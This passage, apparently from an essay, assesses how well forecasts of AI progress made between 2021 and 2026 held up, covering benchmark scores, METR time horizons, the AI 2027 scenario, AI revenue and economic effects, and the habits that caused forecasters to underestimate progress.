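But the forecasts were accurate partly because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open. o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was lower, so o3 had already passed the score they expected for the end of 2025. Respondents predicted progress in the following year quite well, but those who answered before the announcement did not foresee the jump that o3 made.

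### The scores for 2026

The next round of forecasts was also inaccurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18. The ranking is informal because the leaders mostly made public statements, while the other groups gave probabilities.

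Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it on two benchmarks. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. His other three formal forecasts seem likely to fall within the ranges he gave.

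The worst forecast was in research mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a December 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

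Long-range medians from surveys like this can change greatly with the wording of the question and the year it is asked. In the 2023 version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two questions should have similar answers. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey. Another review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Even if they do, the forecast for mathematics was still 28 years too late.

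Other groups' forecasts were closer but still far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert on LEAP, a panel that makes regular forecasts, gave a 60% chance in 2025 that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. In mid-2026, the median forecast of 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question was stricter, since it required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which can add years.

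### Twenty-four hours, then a hundred

One example shows how quickly a careful forecast could go out of date. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 would have brought the horizon to just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent models seemed to be improving faster, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

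In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would have meant hardly any progress since Opus 4.5. But Cotra had other evidence for the higher forecast. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Getting from 12 hours to 100 in the remaining ten months would take a doubling every 3.3 months. METR later estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which gives about 60 hours by the end of December if the trend starts from Opus 4.5. On that estimate, January's forecast was too low by more than half and March's was somewhat high.

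LEAP's forecasters made a similar mistake with less excuse, because they had seen Opus 4.6. Between 20 April and 11 May, they predicted the longest time horizon that AI would reach at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

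Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks and scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. At those odds, AI should manage about five of the ten. By mid-August, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel, and it had done mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not the writing. No AI had come near organising a wedding for 100 guests, and nobody had clearly shown one organising a child's birthday party.

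Cotra judges that the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. This error is much smaller than the one in the time-horizon forecast.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding work and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, they put the pace at about 75%.

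These percentages depend on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by category; counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in the first grading. Their original chart also contained an error, so METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace they had intended to show but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published.

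The scenario overestimated progress on software benchmarks and underestimated revenue growth. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would be 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. For September 2026, it forecast annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion by then.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since changed their forecasts several times. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the team moved its dates only slightly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November all its authors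 forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than lose its AIs, even if it could hire the best people in the world.

The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the rise to 1.9 times the old pace, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

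If METR is right, the model was badly wrong or unlucky. But the 80% is a guess, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, also emphasises. The event in the new forecast hasn't happened, so the forecast can't count as a success yet. The revision shows that a team that spends much of its time on this question can move its dates by a year or more because of one report.

### Revenue, jobs and GDP

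Forecasters did worst at revenue in the 2025 survey, where the median was about half the true figure. Epoch AI found that many respondents had assumed growth of two to three times a year from an outdated starting point. Even with the right starting point of $6.4 billion, tripling gives only $19 billion, while real revenue grew nearly fivefold. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd finds that they had passed $100 billion by July. (Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies may turn out too high.)

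Cautious forecasts were much more accurate for the wider economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is consistent with AI revenue of $100 billion a year, which is only about 0.3% of US output. That revenue could grow fivefold and still be hard to see in GDP.

These forecasts deserve only modest credit, though. Employment and GDP usually change slowly, so predicting little change is right in most years, whatever the forecaster thinks about AI. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions were about things that rarely change.

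### Where the errors came from

Todd attributes his errors to two habits. The first was to forecast about halfway between an old trend and a new one. He often did this in early 2025, when nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Progress then stayed on the faster trend.

Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours has the same problem. Starting from five hours, a year of growth leads to 16 hours on the old trend and 50 on the new one. A forecaster who thinks either trend could hold may reasonably pick a median in between, but the range around it then has to include both. Cotra's 80th percentile was 40 hours, below the 50 hours implied by the new trend.

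LEAP's forecasters seem not to have moved towards the new trend at all. If a time horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April doubled every seven months, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, exactly the experts' median forecast. It would reach 5.8 hours with the 131-day doubling time that METR had published in January for models since 2023, close to the six hours Todd had predicted.

The second habit was to treat percentages as if each point were worth the same. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 10% in a year. One forecaster adds eight points every year, and another multiplies the odds of success by the same factor every year:

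| Year | Adding points | Multiplying the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 38% |
| 3 | 26% | 77% |
| 4 | 34% | 95% |

The two forecasters have the same data and agree that progress is steady, but by year three their forecasts are 51 points apart. The second method isn't always more accurate. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was already 72% after o3, and many respondents expected it to rise quickly towards 90%, but it stopped at 81%.

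Many forecasters also did not trust trends. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual experts and superforecasters nor the median of all their forecasts beat a simple program that extended the current trend. In the 2025 survey, the forecasts for the Cybench benchmark were the furthest off. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend in scores, and others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores in hacking. Both arguments sound sensible, but they led to forecasts that were too low.

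### Bias, selection or real difficulty?

If forecasters keep missing in the same direction, progress may be predictable and they may only need to shift their forecasts. Some evidence supports this. After the forecasts in the 2021 contest proved wrong, Steinhardt made his own for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. Todd also thinks his forecasts improved once he corrected his two errors at the end of 2025.

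However, the bias hasn't been constant. Someone who learned from Simon and Minsky to move every date later would have done even worse on MATH in 2021. The opposite lesson, drawn from MATH, would have led to bad forecasts for driverless cars and would have overshot if applied to *AI 2027*. A more useful correction is to extend the most recent trend on a suitable scale and to be suspicious of reasons why it should slow down. That would have fixed most of the one-year misses on benchmarks. It wouldn't have predicted o3, or the speed-up at Anthropic if METR is right about it, because forecasts made this way adjust only after the trend has changed.

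Selective memory for surprising questions can't explain the main results, because the organisers of the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament chose their questions in advance and reported the unsurprising answers too. But the choice of tasks can still favour AI. People build benchmarks out of tasks that current models fail and developers want to solve, so the scores start low and attract effort to raise them. Cotra says the ten tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also favours AI. Forecasters would have looked less pessimistic in a contest about tasks that are harder to specify, such as those involved in weddings and birthday parties.

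The questions also overlap a great deal. Nearly all the large misses since 2021 come from either the rapid growth of language models in 2021 and 2022 or the rise of reasoning models since late 2024. The misses therefore amount to roughly two surprises, which are much weaker evidence of a permanent bias than dozens of independent ones would be.

The maths forecasts are the hardest to explain by bias or selection. Todd had a forecast for FrontierMath, yet gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, partly because he underestimated the FrontierMath trend. He also expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and benchmark scores could not have shown him how wide it was. Armstrong and Sotala made a similar point in 2012, arguing that people can predict steady work much better than insights. Their example of an insight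 whose date nobody could sensibly predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
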